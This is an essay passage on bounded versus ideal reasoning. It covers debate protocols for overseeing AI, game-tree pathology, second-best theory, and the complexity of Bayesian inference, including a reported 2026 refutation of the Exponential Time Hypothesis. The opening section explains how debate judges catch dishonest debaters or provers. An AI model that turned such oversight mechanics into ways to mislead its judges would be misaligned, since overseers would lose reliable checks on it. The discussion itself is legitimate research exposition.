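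In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater as well as the judge can work with limited computation. It applies to questions that a known procedure could answer given enough time, including procedures that call for many human judgements. Suppose the procedure takes a million steps and the debaters disagree about the result. They compare their records of the halfway point. If the records differ, the mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After 20 comparisons they have narrowed the disagreement to one step, which the judge can check. Because the honest debater has carried out the procedure, it always knows what the record should contain, so an opponent gains nothing from having far more computing power.

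The honest debater could defend the fast test for the 600-digit number in this way, as long as the judge accepted the test as valid. The method does not help when a system has learned to recognise right answers but has no step-by-step procedure to show the judge.

The same three researchers addressed some of these cases in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. When the dishonest prover divides the range of possible factors in two, the estimator can give each half a 50% chance of containing one. The prover does not know which half contains one either, so it cannot say which estimate is wrong. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake and needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

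The estimator is much like a market that prices a bet on a distant digit of π at 10 cents, and the prover is like the trader. In both cases, a reasoner with limited computation can defend a probability without knowing the answer, because its opponent's computation is limited too.

This protection makes some arguments harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose the prover gives an argument with 1,000 independent steps, all correct, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. The estimated chance that every step is correct is then only 37%, although each estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small errors. Researchers do not know how many of the arguments that people need to check are stable, or can be made so.

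### Does an empty solution reveal the missing requirement?

Yudkowsky's advice works well for logical uncertainty. Telling someone to "calculate the digit" doesn't help if they can't calculate it, and this failure suggests requiring probabilities to be sensible before a proof is available. Garrabrant and colleagues turned that requirement into a definition and worked out its consequences on paper. The advice also worked for the agent that approves its successor by simulating it exactly.

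Shannon's theorem on secrecy and the theorem on debate are substantial results about unlimited reasoners, so they lack Yudkowsky's warning sign of a paper that was too easy to write. Neither indicates that limited reasoners would face a different problem. People noticed the difference by looking at limited reasoners. Diffie and Hellman asked what an eavesdropper could do in a reasonable time, and Barnes and Christiano watched people debate. Defecting for 100 rounds is also a definite answer, and it seems suspicious mainly because people often do something else.

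In all four cases, the missing requirement is a limit on time or memory. Adding it gives Simon and Russell much of what they wanted, since theorists can no longer leave those limits for later. But theorists can still study the limited problem without writing a practical program. Neyman did not have to build his machines, and the program that computes a logical inductor's prices is far too slow to be practical.

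Requiring every unbounded algorithm to be a limit of bounded ones, as the defender of MIRI's work wanted, would not have avoided these problems. With more and more time, a reasoner approaches certainty about a fixed digit of π, and an eavesdropper eventually breaks any fixed public key. With more and more memory, a player can eventually count the rounds of any fixed game. But if the digits become more distant and the keys and games longer while the reasoners' resources grow more slowly, the reasoner remains uncertain, the messages probably stay secret and the players can still cooperate. Jaynes's warning about passing to an infinite limit too early applies here, because the answer depends on whether the theorist makes the computer infinite before letting the problem grow.

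## Whether a closer approximation to the ideal is a better one

An unbounded solution can guide practice only if programs improve as they come closer to it. A program can come closer by carrying out more of the ideal procedure, for instance by searching deeper, or by choosing the ideal move more often. Programmers can control how deeply a program searches, but they want it to choose better moves.

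### Games in which deeper search makes play worse

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which looking further ahead makes a decision more and more random. Game programmers used to assume that looking further ahead improves a decision. Don Beal discovered the effect independently, and researchers now call it game-tree pathology.

A small model reproduces the effect. Every position offers two moves with independent results, and the player to move can win if at least one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position. If the share of won positions is the same at every depth, it must be about 62%, because 1 − 0.62² is about 0.62. The program's evaluation function estimates whether the player to move can win, and it is wrong 10% of the time.

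When the program looks one move ahead from a lost position (38% of the total), it must evaluate both next positions correctly, so it errs with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In a position with exactly one winning move (47%), it errs if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which happens 9% of the time. If both moves win (15%), it errs only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. The average error rate is 11.7%, which is worse than with no search. Searching further ahead raises the error rate more.

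| Moves searched ahead | Errors if the two moves are unrelated | Errors if the two moves usually have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 1.3% |

In the last column, the two moves have the same result in four out of five positions and unrelated results in the rest. A player who can win therefore usually has two winning moves. The program makes an error only if it misjudges both, so search removes more errors than it adds.

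A program that searched either game to the end would make no errors. But in the game with unrelated moves, searching further ahead would make the program play worse until the search could reach the end.

Nau later found pathology in a game that people could play. Players take turns cutting a board of randomly marked squares in half and discarding one half, and the mark on the last square decides the winner. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, he found that the pathology disappeared in a version where neighbouring squares tended to favour the same player.

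### Why deeper search helps in chess

Chess resembles the version without pathology. A player who is a queen ahead will still be a queen ahead after most moves, so positions close together in the tree usually have similar values. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues, 2007) studies this similarity together with the number of moves available and the number of different values an evaluation can take.

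The model also treats evaluation errors crudely. A program that misjudges positions by about a pawn will often be wrong about close positions, but it will rarely mistake a queen's advantage for a loss. In *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, Luštrek (2004) gave positions a continuous range of values, and the pathology usually vanished. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) also concludes that a suitable model of the errors is enough to remove the pathology.

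Deeper search in chess can help even without an evaluation function. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal and Martin Smith found in 1994 that programs which assigned random numbers to the final positions played better when they searched further. The highest of 30 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.97, and the highest of three averages 0.75, so a search that keeps the highest number favours positions with many legal moves. Shannon had included the number of legal moves in his evaluation function, but these programs took it into account just by following the rules of chess as they searched.

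In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper helped his chess program, Belle. He had it play twenty-game matches against a copy that differed only in searching one move deeper. In a second experiment, he compared versions at a wider range of depths.

| Single moves searched | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 |
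| 8 | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 |

Monroe Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. Searching one move deeper took Belle about 5.5 times as long, so by his estimate each extra move should have added about 250 points. Every increase in depth did make Belle stronger, but the gains were close to his prediction only at shallow depths and were smaller than predicted at greater ones.

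Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search has almost always produced better players in popular games such as chess and checkers. Programmers learned this by playing games, while for some years mathematical models predicted the opposite. They could not have learned it from the definition of perfect play, because minimax plays perfectly at full depth even in pathological games, where searching deeper but short of full depth can make play worse. Researchers have since also found pathology in Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search, in artificial games designed to share some properties of chess.

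### The second best

Minimax is the right way to combine the values of positions when those values are exact. When they are guesses, one condition for perfect play has failed, and following the rest of the procedure may no longer be best. Nau and two colleagues designed a search that allows for errors in its evaluations. In their experiments it did better than minimax, sometimes by a wide margin, and searching deeper never made it worse.

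Economists have had a general theorem about such cases since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best*. Their colleague Harry Johnson encouraged them, as Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. They proved that when an optimum requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, the best achievable outcome generally requires departing from the others too, even though they could still be met.

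Suppose a factory can sell Q thousand tins of paint at a price of 12 − Q euros each. Making a tin costs 2 euros and does 2 euros' worth of damage to a river. The ideal output is 8,000 tins, where the price equals the full cost of 4 euros. The factory will produce this amount if competition forces it to sell at cost and the government charges it for the damage.

| Competition? | Charge for damage? | Output (thousands) | Net benefit to everyone (thousand euros) |
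|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 32 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 30 |
| No | No | 5 | 27.5 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 24 |

Without competition, the factory already makes too little paint, to keep the price high. Charging it for the damage reduces output further and lowers the net benefit from 27.5 to 24. Introducing competition without the charge, however, helps. Partial improvements can therefore work, but counting how many of the ideal's conditions a situation meets is a poor way to find them.

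*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem well beyond economics, to the choice of abstract moral and political principles. The theorem applies wherever the conditions interact, as competition and the charge do because both affect output. If two parts of a system don't affect each other, improving one is still worthwhile when the other can't be fixed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state may still be the one closest to the ideal if people measure closeness only by features that are valuable in themselves, of which more is always better. This excludes the paint example, since nobody values output or a pollution charge for its own sake. The principle offers little help to someone with an unbounded procedure, though, because that person knows which steps the ideal program takes, and the principle concerns the results.

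### When less incoherent beliefs are better

The philosopher Julia Staffel and the computer scientist Glauco De Bona have studied an ideal for which partial progress does help. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Real people's probabilities are incoherent, and Staffel and De Bona concluded that reducing the incoherence without removing it does some good if people reduce it in the right direction.

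A forecaster might give a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. One way to score the forecast is to square the difference between each probability and the truth (1 or 0) and add the two squares, so a lower score is better. This forecast scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. The nearest coherent forecast, 50% for each, scores 0.50. Moving halfway there, to 55% for each, lowers the score to 0.505 whether or not it rains. It also makes the forecaster less exploitable. Someone who sold the forecaster a bet on each outcome, each paying one dollar and priced at the forecaster's probability, would be certain to make 20 cents at 60% but only 10 cents at 55%.

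This works for any number of statements because the set of coherent forecasts is convex, so moving a forecast straight toward the nearest coherent one also brings it closer to the truth, whichever statements turn out to be true. The simplex method can stop at the right corner for much the same geometrical reason.

Other ways of reducing incoherence carry no such guarantee. A forecast of 95% for rain and 10% for no rain adds up to only five percentage points more than a coherent forecast, but it scores 1.71 if the day is dry. The second-best problem can also return. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of rain, but the forecaster cannot stop giving it 90%. If the forecaster correctly gives no rain 80%, lowering that figure to 10% would make the forecast perfectly coherent but worsen its expected score from 0.81 to 1.30.

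Finding the right direction takes computation as well. It is trivial with two statements, but with many related ones, even checking whether the probabilities are coherent is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists for such tasks, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

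### Approximating Bayesian inference

The same obstacle affects a reasoner whose probabilities are coherent from the start. In a Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on only a few others. For example, a disease might affect two symptoms, and one of those symptoms might affect a test result. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the probability of one variable given the observed values of others is NP-hard in general.

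One proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause involves at most three of the variables. The proof constructs a network that sets each variable by a fair coin toss, checks every clause, and makes a final variable S true exactly when all the clauses hold. The probability that S is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so anyone who can tell whether this probability is above zero can tell whether the clauses have a solution.

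In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximate inference is NP-hard when it has to take account of evidence. Without evidence, a program can estimate the probability of S to within a percentage point by running the network thousands of times and counting how often S is true.

The network for 3-SAT needs only a small addition to show why. Add an event Z with probability 2^(−2n), such as 2n further coins all landing heads. Then suppose an observer learns that S or Z happened and asks how likely it is that S did. If the clauses have no solution, the answer is 0. If they have even one, the answer is at least

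2^(−n) / (2^(−n) + 2^(−2n)),

which exceeds 0.999999 for 20 variables. An estimate that might be wrong by 49 percentage points would still reveal whether a solution exists. Running the network many times no longer helps, because S or Z might almost never occur.

Some psychologists describe the mind as carrying out Bayesian inference. When critics object that the calculations would take too long, a common reply is that the mind approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), argued that the hardness results rule out this reply as it stands. If P ≠ NP, the results exclude any fast method that comes close to the Bayesian answer on every problem, though brains may well use sampling or rules of thumb. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, also denies that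 the mind approximates Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense.

A better reply is that people and programs don't face every possible problem. How hard exact inference is depends largely on a network's treewidth, which measures how far its connections depart from a simple branching pattern. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid ten variables wide has treewidth 10. For a Bayesian network, treewidth is calculated after linking any variables that directly affect the same third one. Standard methods take time proportional to the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, they take roughly 1,000 × 2^6 = 64,000 steps, while listing every combination would take 2^1000. Engineers often keep the treewidth down by limiting how many variables can directly affect any one variable.

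This reply changes the claim. The program is fast because the problem has a helpful structure, and its answer is exact, not approximate. Some structures may also help approximation. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, looked for such structures and noted that researchers knew less about them than about the conditions for exact inference. Someone who claims that a mind or a machine approximates the Bayesian ideal should therefore state which problems that mind or machine has to solve.

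### Which hardness results survived October 2026

Researchers also asked whether any structure other than low treewidth could make exact inference fast on all networks that have it. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued that none could, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag pointed out that a 3-SAT algorithm faster than exponential, but not polynomial, would refute the hypothesis without showing that P = NP.

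On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released just such an algorithm, found by AI, and Anthropic released another. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the refutation in *Computational Complexity*, their blog, two days later. The new algorithms take about

2^(c × n log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant c. The fraction multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε. It shrinks far too slowly to make the running time polynomial.

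| Result about Bayesian networks | Assumption behind it | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference is NP-hard (Cooper) | None | Stands |
| Approximate inference is NP-hard (Dagum and Luby) | None | Stands |
| Fast inference needs low treewidth, for variables with any number of values (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Fast inference needs low treewidth, for yes-or-no variables (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | NP-hard problems stay hard even with a separate program for each input size, plus a conjecture about graphs | Stands |

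Cooper's result and Dagum and Luby's need P ≠ NP only for the further conclusion that no fast method exists. The last result in the table is from Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha's *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008), which proved that no family of networks with ever larger treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. The proof assumed a conjecture about how large a grid must appear inside any graph of high treewidth, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. The paper's sharper versions, which assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are no longer supported.

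The conclusion of the 2010 paper may also be recoverable. Its main step translates constraint problems, which require choosing compatible values for many variables, into Bayesian networks of nearly the same treewidth. That step doesn't depend on the hypothesis, which is used to prove an earlier theorem about constraint problems. Martin Grohe and colleagues had proved a less precise theorem from a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this assumption is that no algorithm can find k people who all know each other among n people in time F(k) × n^c, with the same power c for every k. Using their theorem instead should still rule out polynomial-time algorithms for networks of unlimited treewidth, but it would not give the old estimate of how quickly the running time must grow.

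Complexity theorists have begun similar repairs elsewhere. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, returned to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only running times whose exponent is n raised to a power below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). Many old results still hold under it in a slightly weaker form. For example, for 3-SAT problems that fit on a flat surface without crossing links, the old hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the weaker one still rules out n^0.49. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, used the assumption about groups of acquaintances to recover other results, including several limits that depend on treewidth.

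Anyone who argues that a practical system can never approach an ideal should check what the proof assumes. Hundreds of studies had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though not everyone believed it. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had publicly doubted it, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

However, its failure does not make the ideal attainable. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type offer no gain on general 3-SAT problems below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Even in theory, the refutation provides no known improvement for some hard problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several whose solutions must form a connected network.

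NP-hardness is a safer basis for such an argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "never". If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, which may or may not arise in practice. Engineers routinely check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables using programs for satisfiability, which includes 3-SAT as a special case, although the same programs can fail on artificial problems with a few hundred variables.
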